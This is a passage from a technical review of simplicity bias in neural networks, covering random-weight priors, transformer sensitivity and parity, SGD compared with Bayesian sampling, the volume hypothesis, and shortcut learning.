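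The curves for SELU, tanh and sine also had "shoulders", which Teney and colleagues could not explain. They suggest the shoulders are linked to these three functions outputting negative values more than the others do.

SELU's result is surprising because it behaved like ReLU in multilayer perceptrons. The difference may arise because SELU's average output is zero for standard normal inputs.

| Activation | Complexity of GPT-2's sequences | Average output |
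|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Lower than with GELU | 0.40 |
| GELU | Relatively low | 0.28 |
| Gaussian bump | Low at first, high at large gains | 0.71 |
| SELU, tanh, sine | Higher than with GELU | 0 |

An activation function with a positive average output, such as ReLU in multilayer perceptrons, makes the representations of different inputs more alike. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe the same effect in untrained transformers. They found that GELU in the feed-forward layers pulls the representations of different sequences towards a shared direction, and that attention strengthens the pull by averaging within each sequence. The network then favours whichever tokens happen to match that direction. This would explain the different levels of complexity in the table, though not the shoulders.

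### What repetition measures

A language model's function takes the text so far and returns the next token. This function can be simple without producing much repetition, although Teney and colleagues expect the two to go together. For example, the rule "choose the next entry in the vocabulary" is very simple, yet it produces 100 different tokens, which LZ cannot compress. Repetitive output also doesn't prove that the function is simple. If a network keeps producing one token, we see only how it responds to repetitions of that token, and its response to other texts could be erratic.

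Li and colleagues sampled the function more widely by giving untrained models thousands of random texts. In a small GPT-2, the most common top prediction accounted for 2.6% to 6.75% of the texts, depending on their length and the random weights. In a version with 1.2 billion parameters, it accounted for 10.2%. If predictions were spread evenly across the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each token would account for 0.002%. The function is therefore very strongly biased towards one token, but it is far from constant, since about 90% or more of the texts led to other tokens.

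Li and colleagues call the preference robust across architectures, but their figures for a small LLaMA-2 are only 0.06% to 0.09%. LLaMA models use a gated feed-forward layer, which multiplies a Swish output by a second signal that is negative as often as it is positive. This makes the average output zero, which probably explains why the preference nearly disappears.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) observed in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that untrained language models tend to generate repetitive sequences. They had random-weight GPT-2 models generate a million sequences of ten binary tokens, and defined complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces the sequence when repeated. A row of zeros has complexity 1, and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Sequences with low complexity were exponentially more likely.

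The effect was much weaker on sequences of 100 tokens:

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Fair coin | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, smallest version | 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest version | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, largest version tested | 46.34 |

With 100,000 sequences from each source, the difference between the untrained network and the coin is statistically beyond doubt but tiny. The same average would result if one network in 270 produced a constant sequence and the rest produced sequences as random as coin flips. Nearly all the simplicity of the trained models' sequences must therefore come from training.

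Greedy decoding probably accounts for much of the contrast with the later experiment. If a network gives one token a probability of 51% and the other 49%, greedy decoding picks the first every time, whereas sampling gives something close to coin flips. Repetition under greedy decoding is therefore evidence that the network's ranking of tokens changes little as the text grows, but not that its probabilities strongly favour simple sequences.

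Some repetition also develops during training. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that transformers repeat themselves early in training even when their training data contains almost no repetition. The form of this bias varies with the task. On one task, the share of repeated neighbouring tokens did not rise significantly, and the bias appeared only as lower entropy among the tokens in a sequence.

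### Sensitivity in transformers and LSTMs

A more direct test gives the network every possible input, or a large sample of them. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) did this in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, using strings of bits, mostly 20 bits long. They measured sensitivity, the fraction of single-bit changes that change the output, which is about 0.5 for a Boolean function picked at random. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory.

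The weights came from four distributions: uniform between −10 and 10, Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10, and the uniform and normal versions of Xavier initialisation, which is used in practice. With the two wide distributions, most transformers had very low sensitivity and LSTMs had much higher sensitivity. With both Xavier versions the gap narrowed, because LSTMs also had low sensitivity, though still somewhat higher than transformers. In a network with 256 units per layer, the Xavier normal version has a standard deviation of 1/16, which is 160 times smaller than that of the wide Gaussian. The large gap therefore appeared with weights far larger than those at the start of ordinary training.

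Bhattamishra and colleagues also looked for random networks that compute parity on five-bit strings. There are about 4.3 billion Boolean functions of five bits, and an unbiased draw would pick each with equal probability. Among 10 million small LSTMs with weights between −10 and 10, about one in 30,000 computed parity, but none of 10 million transformers did. This puts the probability for transformers below roughly one in three million, which could still be well above the one in 4.3 billion expected by chance.

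Although parity is highly sensitive, it is simple by program length, because a network that reads bits in order needs to remember only whether the number of ones so far is odd. LSTMs thus strongly favour at least one simple function that transformers rarely produce, so the LSTM result is not evidence against a simplicity bias in general.

Depth raised sensitivity in both designs, though transformers with 12 layers were still much less sensitive than recurrent networks with one. Width lowered the sensitivity of transformers, whereas Teney and colleagues found that it had no effect in multilayer perceptrons. This is probably because Bhattamishra and colleagues kept the range of the weights fixed, so wider networks had larger attention scores. Large scores make attention put nearly all its weight on a single token, as Bhattamishra and colleagues saw in their random transformers. Transformers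 with such "hard" attention can provably compute only functions of low average sensitivity. Large weights can thus raise complexity through gates but lower sensitivity through attention.

The difference between the designs partly persisted after training. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels until they made no errors, and the transformers ended with lower sensitivity. When the label was the parity of four particular bits out of 40, transformers generalised almost perfectly, even with up to 20% of the training labels flipped, while LSTMs fitted the training set but did no better than chance on new strings. When the label was the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs generalised, but transformers had difficulty fitting even the training data.

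Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that low sensitivity does not directly explain these successes. They also found that transformers and LSTMs performed similarly on sparse parity and majority tasks when the strings varied in length, and that trained transformers were no less sensitive than LSTMs on two sets of film reviews.

### Why parity is hard for transformers

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, offer a theory for these results based on the averaging in attention. Without normalisation, if the weights stay fixed as n grows, flipping one of n bits changes the output at any other position by at most order 1/n. Flipping any bit reverses the parity, so a network that computes parity must amplify a very small difference.

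Large weights can do this, and so can layer normalisation. If a layer's values are nearly equal, their standard deviation is small, and dividing by it magnifies whatever differences exist. A standard deviation of 0.001 multiplies them by 1,000. Hahn and Rofin take the largest such factor in each layer and multiply these factors together to get the "blowup". Leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that vanishes for long inputs, they prove that

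C × average of blowup² ≥ S / √n,

where C depends on the size of the weights and S is the average number of bits whose flip changes the output.

| Function | S | S / √n |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | n | √n |
| Majority | about √n | about constant |
| First bit | 1 | 1/√n |

For parity, either the weights or the blowup must keep growing as strings get longer. Going from 100 bits to 10,000 raises the bound about tenfold, while the bound for the other two functions does not grow. In trained networks, Hahn and Rofin found the predicted trade-off between weight size and the logarithm of the blowup, and for parity the two combined had to be larger for longer strings. Besides its effect on random-weight networks, layer normalisation therefore gives a carefully tuned network a way to compute highly sensitive functions.

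Such tuning is fragile because a small random change to the weights usually disturbs the blowup and makes the sensitivity collapse. Hahn and Rofin prove that, for long enough strings, even a tiny change shifts a parity network's outputs by a mean squared distance of about 1, provided the network is much wider than it is deep. The correct answers are −1 and 1, so a network that always answered 0 would do about as well.

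The theorem implies that highly sensitive functions occupy little volume in parameter space, which explains why transformers with random weights rarely compute them. It also implies that any solution for parity lies in a sharp minimum. Gradient descent tends to find flatter minima, so the same geometry would favour low sensitivity in trained networks too. However, the theorem concerns the shape of the loss and does not prove where training ends up.

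Experiments on short strings agreed with the theory. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, and sharpness rose steadily with length for parity but hardly at all for majority or the first bit. They also trained transformers on some of the inputs and outputs of random ten-bit functions. The learned functions were less sensitive than the originals, and new networks trained on the complete learned functions settled in flatter minima than networks trained on the originals.

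Parity becomes easy if the transformer can write down intermediate results, such as the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit, so its sensitivity does not grow with the length of the string. Sharpness stayed low in this setting even at lengths of around 300. The limitation applies to answers computed in a single pass, so language models that reason in writing may avoid it.

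*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a stronger result about random-weight transformers. With probability 1, a random-weight transformer that reads long enough strings has some strings for which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such strings, but neither does the function that returns the first bit, because flipping that bit always changes the output. The theory therefore predicts that transformers effectively cannot learn the first-bit function, although Hahn and Rofin's bound allows it. But in the paper's experiments, transformers learned it at practical lengths.

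## Tests of whether the architecture's bias explains trained networks

Trained networks could favour simple functions for the same reason random-weight networks do, or gradient descent could replace the initial bias with one of its own. To tell these apart, researchers can use Bayes' rule to predict what trained networks would compute if gradient descent added no bias.

### The Bayesian picture

Suppose someone draws random weights many times and keeps only the networks that label every example in a training set S correctly. Among the networks that remain, a function f appears with probability

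P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits all the examples, and 0 if it does not.

P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit, written as P(U) in the PAC-Bayes bound. P(f | S) is the posterior.

For example, suppose only three functions fit the data, and their prior probabilities are 0.008, 0.0015 and 0.0005. Dividing each by their sum, 0.01, gives posterior probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. The data eliminates all other functions but leaves the ratios between these three unchanged. If the prior favours simple functions, the posterior favours the simple ones among those that fit.

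Guess-and-check samples from the posterior by definition, but training may not. P_SGD(f | S) is the probability that SGD, starting from random weights, ends at f. If it matches the posterior, the architecture and the weight distribution are enough to predict the result of training; otherwise, training adds a bias of its own.

### A million trained networks

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues estimated both distributions in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). In the main experiment, a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images. Two trained networks counted as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, so there were 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions. The researchers trained the network a million times from different random weights, stopped each run once it fitted the training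 set, and counted how often each function appeared.

Guess-and-check would never fit 10,000 images, so the posterior was estimated by taking the Gaussian process that describes a very wide version of the network, conditioning it on the training data and drawing a million samples.

Both distributions put 90% of their probability on the same few tens of functions, and each function's two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process, so gradient descent did not improve generalisation here.

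The posterior must strongly favour accurate functions to produce such low errors. There are 100 ways to get exactly one test image wrong and about 10^29 ways to get fifty wrong. For one error to be a more common result than fifty, a labelling with one error must therefore be, on average, more than 10^27 times as likely as a labelling with fifty. Mingard and colleagues estimated the posterior probability of randomly chosen labellings at every error level and found that it fell roughly exponentially as the number of errors increased. Labellings with more errors were also more complex, as measured by the share of test images that lie close to a decision boundary.

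The agreement on individual functions is less impressive than it looks, because much of the match over hundreds of functions may come from agreement about a few ambiguous digits. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so a function's probability is roughly the product of the probabilities for each image. Suppose only two images are difficult, and a network gets the first wrong 30% of the time and the second 20% of the time. The four possible functions then have probabilities of 56%, 24%, 14% and 6%. Two methods that agree on these two error rates will also agree on the probabilities of all four functions.

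The match also held, though sometimes more loosely, for other optimisers and architectures. Mingard and colleagues tested convolutional networks on photographs of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), an LSTM on film reviews and a fully connected network on measurements of the ionosphere. On the ionosphere data, networks trained with Adam did slightly better than the Gaussian process, with an error of 4.59% against 5.41%.

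On the clothing images, adding max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, lowered the trained network's error from 2.25% to 1.96%. It also made the most accurate function more probable, both in the posterior and among the trained networks. This is evidence that an architectural change can improve a trained network by improving its prior.

The NTK, which is meant to describe gradient descent, matched SGD less well than the random-weight prior did. The functions it found covered only 65.8% of the SGD runs, although its average error was similar, at 1.69%. Mingard and colleagues suggest this may be because the NTK assumes infinitely small steps.

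They conclude that the architecture's prior mostly determines which functions SGD finds, and that the optimiser, batch size and learning rate matter less. The evidence comes mainly from wide networks on fairly easy two-class tasks. They cite a study by Wenzel and colleagues (2020), which approximated the posterior of finite networks by a different method and found larger differences from SGD. Like the group's earlier work, their experiment barely varied the strength of the prior.

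### Varying the strength of the prior

In 2025, Mingard and colleagues deliberately weakened the simplicity bias of tanh networks by increasing the standard deviation of the weights, σ_w, from 1 to 8. Large weights push a deep tanh network into the chaotic regime, where the bias is weaker. The networks had ten hidden layers of 40 units and computed Boolean functions of seven inputs. For each σ_w, they estimated the prior, P(f), from 10^8 random draws of the weights. At σ_w = 1, the prior closely resembled that of a ReLU network.

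They then chose target functions of different complexity and trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, using the SGD variant from the 2018 study. They started from 1,000 random sets of weights, stopped each run when the network fitted all 64 examples, and tested it on the other 64 inputs.

On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ_w = 8. The function that the σ_w = 1 networks learned most often was usually simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks usually learned functions more complex than the target. The difference in accuracy shrank as the targets became more complex, and both groups did poorly on very complex targets.

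The network with σ_w = 8 still has a strong simplicity bias by one measure. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. The average probability is 3×10^-39, so each of the simplest functions has a probability of about 3×10^-14, which is too low to confirm by direct sampling.

A bias of 10^25 towards simple functions is not enough to offset the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. P(K), the total prior probability of all functions with complexity K, stays flat only if P(f), the prior probability of a single function, halves with every extra bit of complexity. Mingard and colleagues measured a nearly flat P(K) at an initial weight scale of σ_w = 1.

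At σ_w = 8, P(f) falls too slowly with complexity to offset the growing number of functions. As a rough estimate, it drops by a factor of 10^25, or about 2^83, between the simplest functions, with an LZ complexity of 7, and patternless ones, with a complexity of about 128. That is a factor of about 2^0.69 per bit. The number of functions doubles with each bit, so P(K) rises by a factor of 2^0.31, or about 1.24. Over 80 bits, this compounds to a factor of more than ten million. A random-weight network of this kind therefore almost always computes a complex function, although any single simple function is much more likely than any single complex one.

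A flat P(K) gives every level of complexity a similar share of the probability, so whether the network learns a simple function depends on the training examples. In the chaotic network, P(K) rises with complexity, and complex functions start with so much more of the probability that 64 examples cannot offset it.

### A limit on complexity

In classical learning theory, restricting which functions a model can learn prevents overfitting. Mingard and colleagues imposed such a restriction by discarding every trained network whose function had an LZ complexity above a cut-off. With 100 training examples, the learners typically could not fit the data when the cut-off was below the target's complexity. They generalised best when the cut-off equalled the target's complexity.

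Raising the cut-off further steadily increased the errors of a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit. A standard bound explains why. If a learner can choose among N functions, then with 95% confidence its error is at most

(ln N + 3) / m,

where m is the number of training examples. There are about 2^(K+1) functions with complexity up to K, so the bound grows in proportion to the cut-off. With 100 examples, it is about 24% for a cut-off of 30 bits and 73%, which is useless, for a cut-off of 100 bits.

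The results for the network with σ_w = 1 hardly changed as the cut-off rose above the target's complexity. In 10,000 training runs, it never found a function with a complexity above about 70, while the network with σ_w = 8 never found one below about 70. The first network behaves as though it had a limit on complexity, even though it can express all the complex functions.

### Predicting the result of training

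If the prior explains these differences, one should be able to predict what SGD finds without doing any training. A function that gives the wrong output for a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. Mingard and colleagues multiplied this by the prior to predict how complex the learned functions would be:

P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^m.

They averaged over the five functions with the fewest errors at each level of complexity, because functions with many errors almost never fit.

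The complexity of the trained network should depend on both P(K) and how well functions at each complexity fit the data. Suppose that the target has a complexity of 20, and that the best functions at that complexity make almost no errors, while the best ones at a complexity of 100 are wrong on 10% of inputs. The complex functions then fit 64 examples with a probability of 0.9^64, or about one in 850. If P(K) is flat, training should end near a complexity of 20 about 850 times as often as near 100. At σ_w = 8, P(K) rises by a factor of much more than 850 between those complexities, so training should end near 100 more often.

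The predictions matched the main features of the SGD results at both values of σ_w, for three targets and several training set sizes. Using one or fifty functions instead of five made little difference. The method is still an approximation, and Mingard and colleagues assume, rather than derive, that the five best functions give the right relative weights. Most of the complex functions are wrong on about half of all inputs, so the five best are far from typical, and the evidence for the assumption is the match with SGD.

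### Digits and photographs

Mingard and colleagues also trained tanh networks with 200 units per layer on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The networks generalised worse with greater depth or σ_w, as with simple Boolean targets. For MNIST, the researchers drew 20,000 random ten-layer networks and measured complexity by the density of decision boundaries around the images. Raising σ_w from 1 to 2 made complex functions much more common.

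They then corrupted 25% or 50% of the MNIST training labels, which makes the target more complex. The networks with the stronger simplicity bias lost much of their advantage. This fits the Boolean results but is weaker evidence, because the image problems are too large to calculate how well the functions at each level of complexity fit the data, so there is no prediction from the prior to compare with SGD.

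### Whether σ_w changes only the prior

The experiments vary σ_w to change the prior, but this also changes where training starts. Jacot, Ged and colleagues showed that in the chaotic regime, all inputs are unrelated under the NTK of a very deep network. Gradient descent could therefore generalise worse at large σ_w because the training process itself has changed.

In the image networks that Das and colleagues trained, σ_w affects training but should hardly affect the functions that the networks compute beforehand, because batch normalisation divides out the scale of the preceding weights. Under SGD with a low learning rate and batches of 128, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at σ_w = 0.1 to 58.6% at σ_w = 2.5.

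One likely cause is the size of the steps relative to the weights. If multiplying the weights by 25 leaves the function unchanged, the gradient becomes 25 times smaller. Since the weights are also 25 times larger, an SGD step changes them 625 times less relative to their size. The size of Adam's steps does not depend on the overall size of the gradient, so the relative change is only 25 times smaller. This agrees with Das and colleagues' finding that σ_w has a much weaker effect with Adam.

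Training for longer did not help SGD. Even after 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300, the spread in accuracy was almost the same. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, worked if it was strong enough. Das and colleagues measure its total effect as

T = λ × (sum of the learning rates over all steps),

where λ is the strength of the decay. Decay alone would shrink the initial weights by a factor of e^(−T).

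| Strength of decay λ | T | Share of the initial weights left | Spread in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.94 | 39% | 17.4 points |
| 0.005 | 4.7 | 0.9% | below 1 point |

Both rows use batches of 128 and an initial learning rate of 0.01, and T is calculated as if that rate stayed constant. A standard recipe with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images removed the spread completely and reached 94.2% accuracy.

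Das and colleagues show that a good training recipe erases the effect of the initial weight magnitude, σ_w. They conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from the regularisation that builds up during training, not from the parameter-function map at initialisation. Their experiments do not establish this, because every run used an architecture with its own bias. If σ_w hardly changed the prior in the first place, erasing its effect is little evidence about whether the prior survives training.

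Their results do raise doubts about the image experiments of Mingard and colleagues, who used SGD with the same low learning rate of 0.001. Part of the harm from large weights in those experiments could have come from training and might disappear with a better training method. The Boolean results are less open to this doubt. If large weights had hurt mainly by disrupting gradient descent, a prediction that involves no training should have failed at σ_w = 8, and it did not. Mingard and colleagues also report broadly similar behaviour with other optimisers and loss functions, and that SGD closely matched an exact Gaussian process calculation in a similar Boolean set-up.

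### Starting from a complex function

Alternatively, the function computed by the initial weights may directly influence the function the network learns, so that a network that starts simple stays simple. Ramasinghe and colleagues argued for such an effect in *How You Start Matters for Generalization*. They studied networks that each store one image and found that those that started with high frequencies learned high frequencies better.

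Teney and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, whose bias towards a certain level of complexity influences both the untrained network and the solutions that gradient descent finds. If the architecture favours simplicity, weights that compute complex functions still exist, but neither random draws nor gradient descent is likely to find them. To test this explanation against alternatives, they took an architecture biased towards simplicity and started gradient descent from weights that computed a complex function. Training did not lead to a complex solution.

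This is good evidence that training can reach a simple function without starting from one in such an architecture. It does not show whether the architecture or gradient descent is responsible. Training could end at a simple function because simple functions fill most of the parameter space, or because gradient descent moves towards them from almost any starting point.

The result also may not apply to other architectures. In preliminary experiments by Teney and colleagues, tanh networks kept more of a high-frequency target they had been trained on earlier than ReLU networks did. The starting function could therefore matter more in architectures with a weaker simplicity bias.

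### The guess-and-check dispute

Guess-and-check draws networks at random and keeps those that fit the training data. It involves no training process, so there is no need to separate the effect of training from that of the prior. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2022), Chiang and colleagues argued that randomly drawn networks generalise well as long as they fit the training data with a low loss. According to Pakman and colleagues, this paper proposed the volume hypothesis, under which the bias of SGD plays only a secondary role.

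Teney and colleagues accept the result but think the title gives the wrong reason for it. They could replicate it with squared error as the loss function, but not with their Fourier network. Bad solutions with a low loss also exist in an ordinary network, but random weights rarely produce them. On this account, guess-and-check works because of how the architecture turns weights into functions, and the shape of the loss matters little.

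Peleg and Hein reached the opposite conclusion in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024). Pakman and colleagues report that Peleg and Hein compared guess-and-check with SGD on two-class tasks with up to 32 training examples, and that the guessed networks generalised worse. Peleg and Hein attributed the earlier success of guess-and-check to how Chiang and colleagues initialised the networks and normalised the loss. They also found that widening the networks improved SGD's results but not guess-and-check's, which suggests that the prior does not explain why SGD benefits from extra width.

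The training sets had to be tiny. A learner with no bias would need about four billion guesses to match 32 binary labels, and 10^600 to match the labels of 600 images in ten classes. A good prior lowers these numbers, but not enough to make guessing practical on ordinary datasets.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues avoided this limit in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026). Their method, which Pakman and colleagues describe as a use of molecular dynamics, a physics technique for simulating moving particles, estimates how much of the parameter space has each combination of training loss and test performance. In many of the models, most of the volume with a low training loss contained networks that performed about as well on new data as those trained with carefully optimised SGD, or better. This supports the volume hypothesis on larger training sets, although in one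 example the advantage disappeared once the networks were wide enough.

### Counting networks with binary weights

Pakman and colleagues noticed that the experiment against the volume hypothesis used very little data, while the one in favour used much more. They tested dataset sizes in between, using networks in which each weight is either +1 or −1. The smallest network had 75,958 weights, so there were 2^75,958 possible networks. They aimed to estimate g(A, Q), the number of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

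They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which comes from statistical physics. It walks through the possible networks by flipping a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of g:

1. Flip between three and nine weights and calculate the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair of accuracies by a factor greater than 1, which makes the walk less likely to return there.
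4. When the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, reduce the factor and repeat until it is almost 1.

If one pair of accuracies covers a thousand networks and another covers a million, the walk accepts only one in a thousand proposed moves from the first group to the second. This exactly offsets the second group's larger size. The walk can therefore reach the rare networks that fit every training example, which guessing would never find. Some runs still took more than three weeks.

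The number of networks that fit all the examples peaked sharply at one test accuracy, so a network drawn at random from them would almost certainly have an accuracy close to that peak. Pakman and colleagues compared such a network with networks they trained using Adam and a method for binary weights, either in small batches (labelled SGD) or on all the examples at once. The table shows test accuracy for the smallest network on MNIST.

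| Training images | Random sampling | SGD | All examples at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

The gap between random sampling and SGD shrank from 27.4 percentage points to 6.7. Guessing the digit would give 10% accuracy, and random sampling with 600 images beat that by 65 points without any gradient descent. With 30 images it beat guessing by less than 19 points, and gradient training added more than the architecture did. Training on all the examples at once gave the best results, so small-batch noise cannot be the source of gradient training's advantage.

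Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data is scarce and that the architecture matters more as the training set grows. They think this resolves the conflict between the earlier experiments. The trend was similar for a deeper network, a wider one and the clothing images, but it was not perfectly regular. For the smallest network on the clothing images, the gap to SGD fell from 24.6 points to 7.3 and then rose to 8.4.

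The trend also depends on how one measures the gap, which has to shrink in percentage points as both methods approach 100% accuracy. Random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient training on all the examples at once with 30 MNIST images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. By this measure, the advantage of gradient training grew with the amount of data. However, the ratio fell when random sampling was compared with SGD, and it also fell on the clothing images.

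The amount of data probably isn't all that matters. Mingard and colleagues trained their Boolean networks on only 64 examples, yet the prior predicted the results of SGD well. Those examples covered half of all possible inputs, while 600 images cover almost none of the possible ones. Pakman and colleagues also point out that the match found in 2020 between SGD and Bayesian sampling relied on strong assumptions, such as infinite width, that do not hold for practical networks.

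They prefer to treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, not as a separate explanation. The simplicity bias of P(f) does not depend on the target, but whether a weight setting generalises well does. If the correct labels on the unseen inputs were different, the same region of parameter space could change from good to bad without changing in volume.

With 600 images, the remaining gap for the smallest network on MNIST was between 6.7 and 13.5 points, depending on the training method. It is not clear how large the gap would be in ordinary networks. Binary weights all have the same magnitude, so the counts cannot include the many settings with weights of different sizes that continuous training can reach. Pakman and colleagues used binary weights to make the counting feasible and left continuous weights and larger networks to future work.

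## Changing the bias on purpose: tasks where simplicity helps or hurts

If an architecture's prior strongly influences what a network learns, a different prior should improve generalisation on targets that the usual prior suits badly. The Boolean experiments of Mingard and colleagues give this little support. Even on very complex targets, a weaker simplicity bias did not make their tanh networks generalise well. But a target with almost no pattern gives any learner little to generalise from. "Neural Redshift" proposes that networks generalise best when their preferred complexity matches the target's, and testing this requires targets that are complex but still regular.

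Engineers already use a high-complexity bias when they store a single image in a network. The network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so sharp edges in the image require a high-frequency function, which ReLU networks struggle to represent. Engineers usually replace ReLU with sines, Gaussian bumps or wavelets. They can also give the network sines and cosines of the coordinates, which Teney and colleagues describe as mathematically equivalent to periodic activations. Researchers studied networks of this kind as early as 1988. Image storage is weak evidence for the matching rule, however, because the training data often include every pixel the network has to reproduce, so it can succeed without predicting anything new.

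### Modular addition

For "Neural Redshift" (2024), Teney and colleagues designed a task that does require generalisation. The inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 15. The network must add them, take the remainder after dividing by M, and answer 1 if the remainder is at most M/2 and 0 otherwise. For example, 9 and 8 sum to 17. With M = 10 the remainder is 7, so the answer is 0, while with M = 4 the remainder is 1, so the answer is 1. As one input increases with the others fixed, the answer repeats every M steps, so a smaller M means a higher frequency.

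A ReLU network generalised only with M = 10. With M = 7 and M = 4 it could still fit the training set perfectly, but it failed on new examples. Teney and colleagues then trained tanh, Gaussian and sine networks with a constant multiplier α before each activation function, so that a layer computes

φ(α(Wx + b)).

With these activations, a larger α raises complexity just as larger weights do. Some of the networks generalised on all three versions of the task with the right α. For Gaussian networks, the best α increased each time the task became harder, as the matching rule predicts.

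Other activation functions failed at every value of α, so matching the complexity is not enough. A likely reason is that two networks can have the same complexity score but favour different patterns. Modular addition repeats at regular intervals, so a bias towards irregular high-frequency functions would not help a network learn it. The researchers also had to find the right α by trying many values, because they could not derive it from the rule.

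Teney and colleagues used a multiplier, α, rather than larger weights to avoid side effects on optimisation, but α still has such an effect. Under plain SGD, a network with α = 10 trains exactly like one whose hidden layers have weights and biases ten times as large and a learning rate a hundred times as large. Some of the effect of α could therefore come from the step size rather than the prior, though the step size would not obviously explain why the best α increases with the frequency of the target.

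### Colour or digit

Simplicity bias can cause shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy cue that happens to predict the labels in its training data. Teney and colleagues tested whether α affects which cue a network uses. Each image showed a handwritten digit next to a uniform band of colour, and the target was a number between 0 and 1, proportional to both the digit and the intensity of the colour. A network could do well in training by using either cue. In each of two test sets, only one cue still predicted the target.

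The networks had two layers with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations. When α was small, the random-weight networks had low LZ complexity and the trained ones learned the colour more easily. Accuracy on the digits peaked at an intermediate α and then fell. It fell most with sine activations, where complexity rose fastest. Teney and colleagues interpret the peak as the point where the complexity the network is biased towards matches that of recognising digits. All the networks were trained on the same data, so the data did not cause the difference in which cues they relied on.

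### Useful features that networks ignore

An earlier study, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), seems to contradict this result. Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by the number of cuts needed to separate two classes. A linear feature needs one cut. In a "slab" feature, the classes alternate in bands along a line, so five bands need four cuts and seven bands need six.

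"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" trained networks on data with one linear feature and 49 slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. It then shuffled a feature's values among the test examples to see whether the networks used it. Shuffling the linear feature reduced accuracy to chance, but shuffling all the slab features at once had no effect. Four standard convolutional networks trained on images of a zero above a car or a one above a truck likewise used only the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when it had no digit to use.

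The bias can also lower accuracy on ordinary test data. In another experiment, the linear feature was uninformative for 10% of the examples, which limits any classifier that uses it alone to 95% accuracy. The 49 seven-band features still predicted every label, and networks trained on such features alone reached about 100%. With the noisy linear feature present, the networks did not use the others and scored between 94% and 95%. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network, but none solved the problem.

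Multiplying the initial weights by factors from 0.1 to 10 made no difference either, whereas the multiplier in the coloured-digit task had a clear effect. The activation function probably explains much of this difference. The test of initial weights appears to have used ReLU networks, in which the scale of the weights barely changes the prior. Shah and colleagues also found that tanh did not help, but they did not report combining it with larger weights. A multiplier also stays in place throughout training, while gradient descent can change the initial weights. The two results are therefore compatible, but it is not yet known whether a multiplier would make networks use the slab features.

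Starting from a complex solution helped only partly. Shah and colleagues mixed random weights with those of a network that already used seven-band features, then trained the mixture on data that included a linear feature. If at least half of the mixture was random, the network ended up using only the linear feature. With a smaller random share, it still relied partly on the seven-band features, but it began to use the linear feature too, even when none of the mixture was random.

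### How the amount of data affects the choice

Neither study asks whether more data would change which feature a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict that it would. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. For N examples, its length in bits is

cost of the rule + N × bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained.

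Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per label to encode, while a digit rule takes 2,000 bits to describe and leaves only 0.1 bits per label.

| Training examples | Colour rule | Digit rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 bits | 2,100 bits |
| 4,750 | 2,475 bits | 2,475 bits |
| 10,000 | 5,100 bits | 3,000 bits |

The network should use colour with fewer than 4,750 examples and digits with more. There may also be an upper limit on how much training data helps. If a still more complex cue predicts the training labels even better but fails on data from elsewhere, the network will switch to it given enough data.

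To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable cue. A watermark at the edge of the image was a reliable cue within the training data, but using it meant memorising a bank of arbitrary patterns. To estimate how complex each rule was, they trained networks on growing datasets in which only that rule's cue was informative, and added up the extra bits needed to encode new labels until the network had learned the rule. By this measure, a rule that takes few examples to learn is simple.

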